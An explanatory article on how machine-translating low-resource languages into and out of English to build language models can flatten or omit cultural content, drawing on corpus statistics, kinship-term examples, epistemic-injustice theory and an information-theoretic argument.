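# Cultural Erasure When Low-Resource Languages Are Machine-Translated to Build Language Models

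## How minority-language text is translated into English to train language models

A large language model learns to predict text from a very large collection of existing writing. For most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, that writing is scarce or does not exist in digital form. Developers fill the gap with machine translation. They translate English text into smaller languages so that models can learn those languages, and they translate text from smaller languages into English to add to the English training data or help build translation systems. The worry is that translation into English can lose whatever was particular to the original, such as the name of a dish, the right way to address an aunt, or a local quarrel that no outsider ever wrote about. This is called cultural erasure, meaning that a group, its knowledge or its language gets less weight in a text or system than people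 had reason to expect. How much is lost depends partly on the quality of the translation and partly on other factors, such as which languages a dataset's builders include.

A low-resource language has little digital text to train on, even if many people speak it. Javanese has tens of millions of speakers and Icelandic has a few hundred thousand. Yet *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (Kunz, 2026) lists only 140 million words of Javanese and about 1.7 billion of Icelandic in FineWeb2, a public collection of web text in languages other than English. The collection has 35.7 billion words of Swedish and 25 million of Northern Sámi, the latter about as much as 250 long books.

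English has far more text than any of these. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) compared four open collections of training text by counting tokens, the words and word fragments into which a model's software splits its input.

| Collection | English tokens | Tokens in all other languages | English share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb with FineWeb2 | 17 trillion | 4.9 trillion | 78% |
| HPLT 3.0 | 16 trillion | 13 trillion | 55% |
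| MADLAD-400 | 1.7 trillion | 2.7 trillion | 38% |
| HPLT 2.0 | 3.9 trillion | 7.2 trillion | 35% |

HPLT 3.0, a collection of web text built by a European academic consortium, holds 16 trillion tokens of English and 3.2 billion of Basque, or about 5,000 English tokens for every Basque one. Some of the gap comes from repeated English text, because the consortium removed near-duplicate pages across the whole collection for most languages, but only within each separate web crawl for English, Russian and Chinese. Basque still has far more text than Northern Sámi.

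Counts of languages need the same caution. HPLT 3.0 covers almost 200 languages. The page for Hugging Face's *fineweb-2* lists 1,811, about a quarter of the world's languages, but most of them contribute very little text.

### How a model is built, and how a machine translates

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of building a language model. The training program has the model predict the next token in a stretch of raw text, compares the prediction with the actual next token, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right token more probable. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. Most of the information a model can later give about wedding customs in Java, for example, comes from this stage. Continued pretraining is a later round of the same procedure on more text, often to add a language or a subject. In instruction tuning, which comes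 next, developers train the model on requests paired with good answers so that it responds to a question instead of just continuing the text.

Neural machine translation rests on the same kind of prediction with one addition, which is that the network also has the source sentence to work from. If x is the source sentence and y₁ to yₙ are the words of the translation, the network estimates

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, x)

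and training pushes this probability up for translations that people have actually made. To translate a new sentence, the system builds a probable y one word at a time.

The system needs a parallel corpus, which is a collection of sentences matched with their translations. Large languages have plenty of these sentences. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) lists the usual sources: proceedings of the European Parliament, European Union law, United Nations documents, news commentary, and sentence pairs that software has mined from multilingual websites. Little of this text deals with cooking, funerals, or other parts of daily life and custom, and most low-resource languages lack even translated parliamentary proceedings.

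*The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu* (Carraro, Zevallos and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest parallel corpus for Nheengatu, a language of the Brazilian Amazon. It contains only 14,500 sentence pairs with Portuguese and is built around the official translation of Brazil's constitution. Adding transcribed conversation to the training data raised the translation system's score on speech by 24 to 27 points on chrF++, a measure of overlap with a human translation, but did not change its scores on written text. A translation system handles the kinds of language that its parallel corpus contains, and a test made only of written sentences would not have revealed this system's weakness on speech.

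General-purpose language models now do much of this translation. They depend less directly on parallel text because they learn much of each language from ordinary pretraining, but they still need some training text in that language.

### Where translation enters

Machine translation is most commonly used to translate English text into other languages. In *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data*, Wang, Lu and colleagues translated FineWeb-Edu, a high-quality selection of English web pages, into nine languages, producing 1.7 trillion tokens. They chose English as the source for its linguistic variety and its "extensive knowledge base". Machine translation is also practical because it can translate as much English as someone will pay for. Human translations are typically too few for pretraining and expensive to add to, as Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out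 in *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining*.

For their experiments, Huang and colleagues used about 150 billion tokens of Swahili translated from English. Kunz reports 570 million words of Swahili in FineWeb2, which is drawn from a web crawl. Even at three tokens per word, the translated Swahili is almost ninety times as large as the Swahili from the crawl.

Developers can get more language pairs from translated text by using English as a pivot, a bridge between two other languages. In *Scaling Low-Resource MT via Synthetic Data Generation with LLMs*, de Gibert, Attieh and colleagues (2025) had a language model translate the English version of the European Parliament's proceedings into seven languages. They then used the shared English text to match those translations with the proceedings' other language versions, which gave them 147 more language pairs.

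Translating minority-language text into English has a less obvious purpose, which is to train systems that translate out of English. A developer building an English-to-Zulu system, for example, may have Zulu text written by people but no English versions of it. Slator's *500-Million-Sentence Dataset Can Boost Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* describes back-translation, in which a machine translates the Zulu into English and the developer trains the new system to produce the original Zulu from that English. Flaws in the English do less harm here because the system is learning to write Zulu, so the English doesn't need to be a faithful record of Zulu life. If somebody then uses the same English as training text in its own right, a model can learn to reproduce those flaws.

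Developers also use translation for instruction tuning. Few languages have large stocks of native questions and answers, so developers translate English ones, and the translations keep the customs in the originals. *The Art of Asking* (2025) gives the example of an English prompt about side dishes for Thanksgiving. The researchers had a model adapt such prompts to the target culture, and for German it set the request in Germany and replaced Thanksgiving with Christmas. Without that extra step, a German model would be trained on a request about an American holiday. Many of the tests that developers use to score models in other languages also began as English tests and carry over customs in the same way.

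Finally, translation can also be used after training. In an approach called translate-then-answer, a service translates a user's question into English, has the model answer in English, and translates the answer back. Developers do this because models have usually been stronger in English. Every question is then translated before the model answers it, whatever the model learned in training.

### FineTranslations, step by step

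The clearest public example of translation into English at scale is FineTranslations, which Guilherme Penedo and colleagues released in January 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. They used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, to translate FineWeb2 pages from over 500 languages into English, producing more than a trillion tokens of parallel text. According to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Releases FineTranslations, a Trillion-Token Multilingual Parallel Text Dataset* (2026), the main purpose is to improve translation out of English, so this is back-translation on a very large scale. Hugging Face also offers the English half as training text for English models and says that it keeps much of the cultural content of the sources, but that claim needs separate evidence. The rest of this section describes the steps at which content could be lost before a model trains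 on the text. Nobody has published a measurement of the loss for most of these steps, so the section reasons from how they work.

The process begins with collecting text from the web. FineWeb2 comes from snapshots that the Common Crawl archive took between 2013 and 2024. Languages that people mainly speak, or write only in private messages, do not appear in these snapshots, and this alone excludes roughly 5,000 of the world's languages. Some of the text that does appear was not originally written in the language, since much of the web in smaller languages is already machine translation.

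Software then labels each page by language, and it confuses small languages with their larger neighbours. After speakers checked samples of HPLT 3.0, Oepen and colleagues estimated that 19 to 31% of the documents labelled Asturian were in another language, often Spanish. For Bosnian the estimate was 66 to 75%, mostly Serbian, though the two languages are so close that the label is hard to get right. These figures do not apply to FineWeb2, which has its own processing. But the weakness is general, so the text a dataset lists under one language can include a fair amount of a neighbouring one.

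The loss is easiest to see in the next step, the choice of languages. Web text in many small languages consists largely of Bible translations and Wikipedia pages. In up to 25 of the HPLT 3.0 language sets, many of them African, biblical sites supply more than half of the documents. To choose languages for FineTranslations, Hugging Face measured the share of Bible and Wikipedia text in each language's portion of FineWeb2 and kept only languages where it was below half. FineWeb2 lists 1,811 languages and FineTranslations has 500-odd, so more than 1,200 were excluded before Gemma began translating.

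There is a decent argument for the rule. A Bible in a small language is itself a translation, and turning it back into English yields one more English Bible, which is of no use to anyone who wants to know how its readers live. But the rule excludes whole languages, not individual documents. If 60% of a language's web text is scripture and encyclopedia, the rule also excludes the other 40%, where the village news, song lyrics and radio station's website would be. Hugging Face could have dropped the Bible pages and translated the rest. Perhaps the rest was too small or too noisy to be worth translating, as it surely was for some of these languages. By contrast, *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open multilingual model with a different purpose, describes training on all 1,811 languages of FineWeb2 in the proportions in which they occur.

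The cap of 50 billion tokens per language does not harm low-resource languages, because only languages such as Indonesian, with 60 billion words in FineWeb2, have enough text to reach it. The cap slightly narrows the gap between languages, though a language at the cap still has several hundred times as much text as Northern Sámi. In the larger languages, the cap requires choosing which pages to use, and many of these languages, including Indonesian, are spoken by people from regional cultures that have little written about them in English.

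Hugging Face made that choice using the FineWeb2-HQ quality classifiers, which exist for 20 high-resource languages, and sampled randomly for the rest. *Apertus* describes the classifiers as selecting "structured and knowledge-rich content", which suits a textbook page better than a grandmother's account of a harvest. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model Based Data Selection* (2025) reports matching the performance of a baseline on FineWeb2 with as little as 15% of the data, so a developer could reasonably decide to discard the other 85%. Equal performance does not show whether the discarded pages held more local content than the ones that stayed. Low-resource languages escape this filter because nobody has built one for them, so their spam and boilerplate go in with everything else.

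Text in every language goes through an early check for toxic and spam-like content. A classifier that is weak in a language can mistake a ritual insult or a frank folk tale for abuse. How often that happened here is unknown but worth finding out, because rejected pages leave no translation to inspect.

The pipeline then cuts each document into chunks of up to 512 tokens, a few hundred words, and translates them with a sliding window that includes some of the neighbouring text as context. *DocHPLT* (2025) lists what sentence-by-sentence translation typically loses: what a pronoun refers to, words the writer left out because the context supplied them, and the links that hold an argument together. Using the window and chunks much longer than a sentence reduces these losses, and the average document in the non-English part of FineWeb is only 976 tokens long, about two chunks. Damage is likely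 in long texts, where an author explains a local term on the first page and uses it freely on the tenth. By then the explanation is outside the window, and Gemma may pick a different English word each time. This is probably a minor loss compared with the others, except for stories and oral histories, which tend to be long.

The quality of the translations varies widely. Kunz had Gemma 3 27B translate a standard test set into English and scored the results with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human translation.

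| Source language | Words in FineWeb2 | BLEU into English |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Sámi | 25 million | 9 |
| Kinyarwanda | 128 million | 23 |
| Tamil | 1.9 billion | 24 |
| Faroese | 101 million | 33 |
| Zulu | 72 million | 39 |
| Swahili | 570 million | 44 |
| Maltese | 287 million | 55 |
| Swedish | 35.7 billion | 56 |

A score of 9 means that Gemma conveyed rather little of what the Northern Sámi sentences meant. The amount of text in a language does not explain the ranking well, since Zulu scores higher than Tamil with a small fraction of the words. The scores come from a benchmark, and the web pages in FineTranslations are messier, so their translations may well be worse. BLEU can also miss cultural loss when the score is high. If a system translates the name of a particular flatbread as "bread", it gets one word wrong in a sentence of twenty, which barely lowers the score. A high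 score is therefore only weak evidence that nothing was lost, though a low one is good evidence of loss.

Hugging Face kept the originals, which partly redeems the design. Each entry in the dataset holds the source chunk beside its English translation, with labels for language and script, quality scores and a reference to the page in Common Crawl. Anyone who reads Faroese can check a translation against the Faroese original, and anyone with a better translation model can translate the text again. A developer can also train on both the originals and the translations. Huang and colleagues tried this with text translated from English, placing each document and its translation in the same training sequence and then continuing with ordinary pretraining. Their model's BLEU score for translation between English and Swahili, averaged over both directions, was 13.18, compared with 9.07 after ordinary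 pretraining alone on the same amount of text.

All of that requires a developer who wants the original text. A developer who only wants more English can use the English column and ignore the original. Pages translated from Northern Sámi and Swedish look much alike there, because Gemma writes fluent English from both.

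## What cultural erasure means and why translation could cause it

Every translation loses something, and readers never miss most of it. Calling a loss "erasure" is a stronger claim, because it implies that a better text was possible. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) reviews nine papers on erasure in language technology and finds that those papers rarely describe the better text. Its own definition requires that description and has six components, which are easiest to follow with an example sentence.

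Northern Sámi has three words where English has "uncle". *Using Linguistic Typology to Enrich Multilingual Lexicons* (Khishigsuren, Bella and colleagues, 2022) lists them as *eahki*, a father's elder brother, *čeahci*, a father's younger brother, and *eanu*, a mother's brother. An invented line from a family memoir might read, "My *eahki* wanted to sell the boat, my *čeahci* refused, and my *eanu* settled it." A fluent system might translate this as "One of my uncles wanted to sell the boat, another refused, and a third settled it." The English reads well, but it no longer shows that a younger brother stood up to his elder brother and that a man from the other side of the family made peace.

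| Component | What it means | In the boat sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Who or what suffers the erasure | Sámi distinctions among kin, and the family roles that go with them |
| Object of analysis | The text or behaviour under examination | The English translation |
| Background conditions | Social or historical patterns that ought not to continue | Norway's long policy of making Sámi children give up their language at school |
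| Base knowledge | What the object of analysis ought to reflect | The Sámi sentence |
| Alternative | A version that reflects the same knowledge and continues the pattern less | "My father's elder brother wanted to sell the boat, his younger brother refused, and my mother's brother settled it" |
| De-emphasis | How the text gives the target less weight than the alternative does | One general word stands in for three particular ones |

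Erasure has occurred, on this definition, if the English gives the target less weight than the alternative would. Nobody has to have intended it.

Liu and colleagues judge erasure against base knowledge because it would be unreasonable to blame a translation for omitting something the original never contained. If the memoir had said only "a relative", then "a relative" in English would erase nothing. They suggest that machine translation is a good place to study erasure because the original shows what the translation should contain. They also cite human translations of Iranian women's fiction, where softening the sexist language can hide the domestic violence the books depict.

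Whether a loss counts as erasure also depends on background conditions, which are harder to assess. Swedish also separates a father's brother (*farbror*) from a mother's brother (*morbror*), and English translations of Swedish novels have long used "uncle" for both. This is the same kind of linguistic loss as in the boat sentence, but hardly anyone would call it the erasure of Swedish culture, because Swedish has a state, a school system and abundant text on the web. A count of lost kin terms therefore cannot establish erasure by itself. The judgement depends partly on history, so people can agree on the count and still disagree about whether it amounts to erasure.

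Liu and colleagues also distinguish erasure from quality-of-service harm, in which a system works worse for some groups than for others, though the two often occur together. Gemma's low score on Northern Sámi is mainly a quality-of-service problem, because many of its sentences will be wrong. The boat sentence is different because nothing in the English is false.

### Omission, simplification and injustice

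A language model has no single original to compare it with, as a translated sentence does, so researchers looking for erasure in models need another standard. *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (Qadri, Davani and colleagues, 2025) takes its standard from media studies. It distinguishes omission, in which a culture does not appear at all, from simplification, in which a culture appears without its complexity.

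To look for simplification, they collected 2,500 descriptions of 50 cities from a language model and paid annotators to code them by theme. Eight of the ten cities whose descriptions had the most cultural content were in the West, and nine of the ten with the least were in Africa or Asia. To look for omission, they asked for travel advice in the form "I like art. Which city should I visit?", varying the interest, and collected 280 answers. Southern European cities came up in 49% of the answers. Eight regions never came up, including Western, Central and Eastern Africa. South Asia appeared mostly in answers to prompts that mentioned liking spirituality.

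Neither study involved translation, and the researchers did not trace the pattern to any training text. They suspect that the model learned it from Western media, which would produce the same result without translation. Their standard is also debatable. Descriptions of African cities mentioned culture about as often as the economy (21% and 20%), so the erasure appears only in comparison with other continents, and Liu and colleagues had to guess that the intended standard was equal treatment. Still, the two categories, omission and simplification, apply well to translation. Hugging Face's rule about Bible and Wikipedia text led to omission when it kept a language out of FineTranslations, and the boat sentence is an example of simplification.

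Philosophers who try to say what is wrong with this, apart from the inaccuracy, usually start with epistemic injustice, Miranda Fricker's term for a wrong done to someone as a knower. It has two main forms, and *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) applies both to languages missing from training data. Testimonial injustice is giving a speaker less credit than she deserves because of prejudice about who she is. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when a gap in a society's shared concepts leaves some people unable to make sense of their experience or explain it to others. The standard example is a woman whose boss harassed her before anyone had the concept of sexual harassment.

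The second description does not quite fit the memoirist, because she has all the words she needs and the gap is in English. *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI* (Mollema, 2025) describes a closer match, contributory injustice, in which a listener keeps using concepts that do not suit what the speaker is saying and wilfully refuses better ones. A translation program has no will, so it does not meet this definition, but a developer who has the Sámi text and trains only on the English comes closer.

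Mollema then adds his own category, generative hermeneutical erasure. He argues that language models push rare concepts to the statistical margins, and that local ways of making sense of things wear away as people come to rely on models for learning and explanation. He calls this the automation of "epistemicide", Boaventura de Sousa Santos's term for the destruction of ways of knowing. His example is the Akan people of Ghana, who explain a person partly through *okra* (what gives life to the body), *sunsum* (an activating principle), *mogya* (blood, as a person's social nature) and *ntoro* (what a father passes on in spirit). In July 2025, Mollema asked ChatGPT four questions, such as "What gives life to the body?", and reports that no answer mentioned any of these concepts.

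Mollema grants that ChatGPT could have defined the words if he had asked for them, but objects that it never uses them unprompted. Four English questions to one system are weak evidence for that, and it is not obvious that someone who asks in English, without specifying a place, should get an Akan answer. Mollema agrees that the Akan answer should not be the default, but it is then unclear what should be. Liu and colleagues use his paper to show how hard it can be to state the alternative.

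Mollema's reply to one objection is more useful. The objection is that marginal and dominant groups share a great deal of knowledge. For example, everybody knows to fill the tank when the gauge points to E. Mollema answers that shared knowledge is safe because it is common in the training data, and that the risk is to knowledge that is rare and has no Western counterpart. If he is right, a test made of widely shared facts will not detect the loss, however large it is.

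In *Tackling Language Modelling Bias in Support of Linguistic Diversity*, Bella, Helm and colleagues (2024) define language modelling bias as uneven performance across languages under similar test conditions. They attribute it both to the technology and to research habits that ignore what language communities need. This is the easiest of these concepts to measure because it doesn't require judging history or anyone's state of mind. But the test must include items that would reveal the loss, such as words for uncles, which would be rare in a benchmark of parliamentary speeches.

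### How a translation drops or replaces things

A lexical gap is a concept that one language has a word for and another does not. Khishigsuren and colleagues count set phrases as words, so English has no gap for "elder brother", which is a fixed expression. It does have a gap for *eahki*, because English speakers have to put together the phrase "father's elder brother" themselves. The researchers identified 37,370 gaps for 198 kinship concepts in 699 languages, using an anthropologist's classification of kinship systems, Wiktionary and native speakers' answers. Speakers of eight languages checked the gaps inferred from Wiktionary and confirmed 99.7% of them.

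Languages other than English also have lexical gaps, or concepts they have no single word for. Hindi has no general word for "cousin", and Korean has words for cooked rice and uncooked rice but none for rice in general. Tamil, like English, has a single word for both grandfathers. *Lexical Diversity in Kinship Across Languages and Dialects* (2023) describes gaps as often reflecting something particular to a community. This makes them a reasonable place to look for cultural loss, though many are accidents of vocabulary. When the world's text is all translated into English, the same set of gaps, those of English, affects text from every language.

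The damage is easier to see in translation out of English than in translation into it. In December 2021, Khishigsuren and colleagues used Google Translate to translate "My brother is three years younger than me" into five languages. Hungarian, Japanese, Korean and Mongolian speakers ordinarily specify whether a brother is older or younger, and in all four languages the system chose the older one, producing "My elder brother is three years younger than me." Only the Russian translation was right. A system translating out of English has to add a detail, and a wrong detail can produce obvious nonsense. When it translates into English, it can drop the detail and still produce a good sentence, so a proofreader wouldn't notice the loss.

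Khishigsuren and colleagues rate a vaguer word as a lesser fault than a false one, because it loses only a little information. That seems right for a single sentence. But a training corpus repeats the loss every time the word occurs, and a model trained only on "uncle" cannot learn the distinction from that text.

When a language lacks a word for something, a translator can always use a phrase to convey the meaning, but a machine translation system may not do so. *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models know how to translate culture-specific items, which are words for things particular to one culture. Models that passed the test translated better overall, but a noticeable share of their translations were poor even for items on which they had answered every question correctly.

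Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Recognized but Not Produced*, found something similar when they asked five open models to write birthday greetings and wedding invitations in Hindi, Tamil and Korean. Each English prompt named the exact relation, such as "father's elder brother". GPT-OSS-120B picked the right kin term from four options 91% of the time but used it in a message only 36% of the time. Part of that gap comes from the test, because the wrong options were not close to the right one and the scoring accepted only listed spellings. The gap is also not a fixed limit of the technology, since the best of the five models, GLM-5.1, produced the right term 72% of the time. The models worked from English into the other languages, the opposite direction from the boat sentence. Still, the results show that a model that can pick a word from a list may fail to produce it.

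*PerCul* (2025), a test of cultural knowledge built on short Persian stories, gives a rough idea of how much of the trouble lexical gaps explain. The researchers looked at questions that a model answered correctly in Persian but got wrong in English translation, and sorted them by cause. In about 27%, the translation was faulty because the West has no equivalent; several Persian terms, for example, had all become "sugar bowl". In another 19%, the translation was correct but had lost a nuance. In the remaining 54%, the English was accurate and the model failed anyway, perhaps because Persian text prompts the model to use Persian cultural knowledge in a way that English text does not.

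Grammar can carry social information too. *When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) describes languages whose word for "you" depends on the speakers' relationship, and Japanese and Korean honorifics, which mark respect for position. English pronouns mark none of this. If a young wife addresses her mother-in-law with the respectful form and her mother-in-law replies with the familiar one, an English reader sees "you" both times. This loss is harder to repair than a missing kin term, because a translator can write "my mother's brother" once, but annotating every "you" in a conversation is impractical.

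Translation systems also favour common words. A system builds a probable sentence, and the most common rendering of a word is usually the most probable, so rarer renderings are passed over even where they fit better. Vanmassenhove (2019), in *Lost in Translation*, argues that systems overgeneralise from their training data and make dominant forms even more dominant, and her experiments found a poorer vocabulary in machine output than in human text. *Machine Translationese* (2021) compares a system's output with the text used to train it, to separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the data. If a word appears in 10% of the relevant places in the training text but only 2% in the output, the algorithm has added a bias of its own.

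Pardasani and Singh's results seem to show this preference. For a mother's mother in Hindi, GPT-OSS-120B wrote *dadiji*, which means a father's mother, but it got the term for a father's mother right in every run. Across the five models, Hindi terms for the father's side scored 43 points higher than their counterparts on the mother's side. But the gap was only 4 points in Korean, and GLM-5.1 showed hardly any in Hindi. If frequency causes the gap, some models have largely overcome its effect.

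A system can also replace something local with something familiar. The translation theorist Lawrence Venuti calls this domestication, in which the translator makes a foreign text read as though it had been written in the reader's own language and for the reader's own culture. Replacing Thanksgiving with Christmas when translating a prompt from English into German is deliberate domestication. A system that translates the Akan *okra* into English as "soul" does the same thing without anyone having decided on it. Translating *eahki* as "uncle" is vague but accurate, because an *eahki* is an uncle. But "soul" has Christian associations from centuries of use that *okra* never had, and a model trained on the translation may learn that the Akan believe what Christians believe. In Liu and colleagues' terms, "uncle" is a generic description, while "soul" adds incorrect information.

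Human translators also do all of this. Antoine Berman, whom Vanmassenhove cites, described several ways in which translation deforms a text, including "quantitative impoverishment", a loss of richness and variety in the vocabulary. His account is a reason to compare machine translation with the work of a good human translator given the same text and reasonable time, rather than with a perfect translation.

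### A second loss through a pivot language

When a system translates through a pivot language, the second step can't use any information that the first step dropped. Bulgarian and French, for example, both mark gender in the adjective for "happy". A Bulgarian woman who writes that she is happy uses the feminine *щастлива*, but Google's system translated this into French as the masculine *heureux*. *On the Integration of Linguistic Features into Statistical and Neural Machine Translation* (2020) suggests that the system first translated the sentence into the English "I am happy", which doesn't mark gender, and then defaulted to the masculine.

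The choice of pivot language matters. *Gender Lost In Translation* (2023) compared English, German and Spanish as pivots. For sentences that show the speaker's own gender, such as the Spanish *me sentí alienada* ("I felt alienated", said by a woman), the results were slightly less balanced between the genders than in direct translation when the pivot was English, and more balanced when it was German or Spanish. A pivot with richer grammar evidently preserves some of the information about gender.

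Giving the model the original text along with the pivot translation also helps. In a pilot in *Large language models effectively leverage document-level context for literary translation* (2023), a model translating between Czech and Polish through English could recover the speaker's gender when it also had the source text. The pilot used only 20 passages per language pair and one evaluator, and using the pivot showed no overall benefit.

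Text that ends up in English has the pivot problem only if it is translated through another language first. This probably happens with some small languages. Nheengatu's parallel corpus is with Portuguese, so the natural route to English runs through Portuguese, and an English page made that way would have passed through two sets of gaps. The problem is much more general for text that goes from English into a third language, and for any service that translates a user's question into English and the answer back.

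### The information argument

Information theory offers a way to state the worry exactly. It measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If the possible values of X have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy of X is

H(X) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and the mutual information I(X;Y) is the amount by which knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about X.

Let O be the original text, T the translation and M the trained model. If the developer trains on the translation and on nothing else connected with the original, the three form a chain, O → T → M, in which anything the model has from the original must have come through the translation. A standard result, the data processing inequality, then says that

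I(O;M) ≤ I(O;T).

The proof takes two lines. The information that T and M together give about O can be split in two ways:

I(O;T) + I(O;M | T) = I(O;M) + I(O;T | M)

In a chain, M carries no information about O beyond what T provides, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, which leaves the inequality. A larger model or a longer training run does not change the limit, because the proof does not depend on how M is produced from T.

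Suppose a language has four equally common words for relatives whom English speakers call "uncle". Each occurrence carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits about which relative the writer means. If the system translates all four as "uncle", and nothing else in the passage identifies the relative, then T does not depend on O, so I(O;T) = 0. By the inequality, I(O;M) = 0 too. The model's choice among the four words can be no better than a random guess, which is wrong three times in four. If two of the words were for the father's side and two for the mother's, and the system kept that distinction, one of the two bits would survive.

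The preference for frequent renderings takes a slightly different calculation. Say that human translators render the name of a certain dish as "dumplings" nine times in ten and keep the local name once in ten. The entropy of their choice is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47 bits.

A system that always picks the more likely option turns a 90/10 split into 100/0, and the entropy falls to 0. Its accuracy looks good because it agrees with the humans 90% of the time. But the local name no longer appears in the English, so a later system trained on that output would have no examples of it.

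The choice between renderings gave a reader at most 0.47 bits of information about the original. If the translators kept the local name in exactly those passages where the dish itself was the subject, their choice carried all 0.47 bits, and the system lost them. If they chose by taste or by their publishers' habits, the choice carried no information about the source, and the system lost only variety. A system that picked the local name at random one time in ten would restore the variety but not the information about which passages deserved it. Studies that measure the richness of a system's vocabulary can therefore count random variation as richness.

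### Where the argument fails

The inequality is a theorem, so one can only dispute whether its conditions hold. The simplest way to break the chain is to train on the originals as well, because M then receives information about O that does not pass through T. FineTranslations makes this easy because it keeps the originals. The inequality then no longer limits what the model can learn, but it is unclear how much the model does learn from a small amount of Sámi among trillions of English tokens.

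A translator can convey more of a term's meaning by explaining it. "My *eahki*, my father's elder brother" keeps everything that "uncle" drops. In the *PerCul* results, the model got a smaller group of questions wrong in Persian but right in English, apparently because the translation added context. So a translation can be more informative than the original, at least for a reader who lacks the background the writer assumed.

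A model may also learn about a culture from other sources. An English-language book on Sámi kinship will explain what an *eahki* is, and a model that has learned from it does not need the memoir to know the term. Such books address much of the worry about general facts, but they don't record particular ones, such as which of this writer's uncles wanted to sell the boat. How much general knowledge survives also depends on how much outsiders have published about a people in English, and they have often published least about the peoples with the least text of their own.

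A more technical objection is that the data processing inequality relies on mutual information, which assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. For such a reader, an encrypted message holds as much information as the plain text. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) instead counts only the information that a reader with limited computing power can extract. By this measure, computation can "create usable information", as decryption does, and the inequality no longer holds. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) starts from the same puzzle that transforming data often helps a learner even though it should add no information, and proposes a measure of the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from a dataset.

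A model trained mostly on English may be able to extract little from a page of Northern Sámi, so it may learn more from an English translation even though the translation contains less of the original. But no reader, however capable, can recover distinctions that the translation has merged. If four words have all become "uncle" and the context gives no clue, the difference between them is lost.

The argument also gives every bit equal weight. When a system translates a Sámi page into English, it discards the spelling, word order, case endings and typing errors, which together probably contain more bits than all the kin terms on the page. Hardly anyone would call the loss of a typing error cultural. A single word for a rite may carry very few bits but matter enormously to the people who perform it. The inequality can show that a model has lost something and set an upper limit on how much it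 retains, but deciding which losses amount to erasure requires Liu and colleagues' other components and people who know the culture.

### The case for translating anyway

A defender of translation can accept the mathematics and still have a good case. Very few people outside Sápmi, the Sámi homeland, will ever read a Northern Sámi memoir. In the original, its story of the boat may reach no foreign reader, and perhaps no model in any useful way. Even if the English version leaves three uncles anonymous, somebody in Nairobi can read it and learn that a family quarrelled over a boat and reconciled. The English version therefore gives Sámi life more emphasis than no translation would. In Qadri and colleagues' terms, the developer has replaced omission with simplification, and most people would make the same choice.

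Liu and colleagues' definition lends this some support. They observe that users of a general-purpose question-answering system trained only on English may still expect it to draw on knowledge written in other languages. That knowledge can then belong to the base knowledge even though the system cannot read it. A developer who declines to translate Northern Sámi for fear of distorting it may therefore contribute to erasure by leaving it out. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024) makes a related charge, that speakers of under-represented languages receive different information from models because developers gave their languages low priority.

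This defence is a good answer to critics who would prefer no translation at all, but few hold that position. It is weaker against those who want the original kept in the training data, or a short gloss after the kin term. Whether a translation counts as erasure depends on what it is compared with, and Liu and colleagues allow even alternatives that the system could not realistically produce. That is generous to critics, since any translation looks like erasure beside a perfect one. It is fairer to compare the translation with an alternative within the developer's means. By that standard, the defence works well for a language where the only practical choice was rough English or nothing, but less well for the 500-odd languages in FineTranslations, where the original is in the next column and including it would add some training time.

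The defence also assumes that translated text is added to native text. A developer with a fixed budget of training tokens may reasonably think that the model learns more from English, and so use the English column instead of the Sámi one. The translation would then displace the original it was supposed to bring to a wider public, and the chain from O to T to M would describe the situation exactly.

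## Tests of what machine translation drops or changes

Researchers can measure how much of a text survives machine translation by comparing the original with the translation. The comparison can reveal several kinds of fault. If a cook lists her *karahi*, the deep round pan of Indian kitchens, among her utensils, translating it as "kettle" is a plain error. "Pan" is correct but generic, which is flattening, and leaving the pan out is an omission. *From Words to Worlds* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts errors in Chinese-to-English translation into seven kinds, including these three, and calls flattening "neutralization". Better systems should remove most plain errors, but flattening can survive even in a translation that any reader would call good.

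Most of these tests concern large languages, and many of them test translation from English into another language. The best evidence on small languages translated into English comes from one collection of recipes.

### A smaller vocabulary

The oldest tests count words. Their simplest measure is the type/token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. "She heats the wok, stirs the pot and washes the pan" has eleven words, nine of them different, so its ratio is 9/11, or 0.82. If a system uses "pan" for all three vessels, only seven different words remain and the ratio falls to 0.64. Longer texts repeat more words, which lowers their ratios, so only texts of similar length are comparable. The measure also ignores meaning, so "She heats the drum, stirs the hat and washes the pan" scores 0.82 too.

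In 2019, Vanmassenhove trained three kinds of translation system on European Parliament debates and had them translate almost half a million new sentences from English into French, and nearly as many into Spanish. The human-written French contained 5.7 different words per thousand, compared with 2.6 in the French from a Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. In Spanish, the figures were 7.6 and 3.0. An older statistical system lost much less variety, with 4.8 in French and 5.9 in Spanish.

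In the same experiments, Vanmassenhove also translated the Spanish side of the training text back into English. The original English had 113,692 different words and the Transformer's version had 40,629. Current systems might lose fewer words, because they can build rare ones out of fragments, while these systems treated each word as a unit. Many of the missing words were probably names and misspellings.

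Most tests of translation examine only the output, but Vanmassenhove then trained new systems to translate the machine-made English back into the original French or Spanish. In all six comparisons, their output had a slightly higher type/token ratio than the output of systems trained on human English. This supports the usual defence of back-translation, but the experiment did not test a model that learns to write from the poor English itself.

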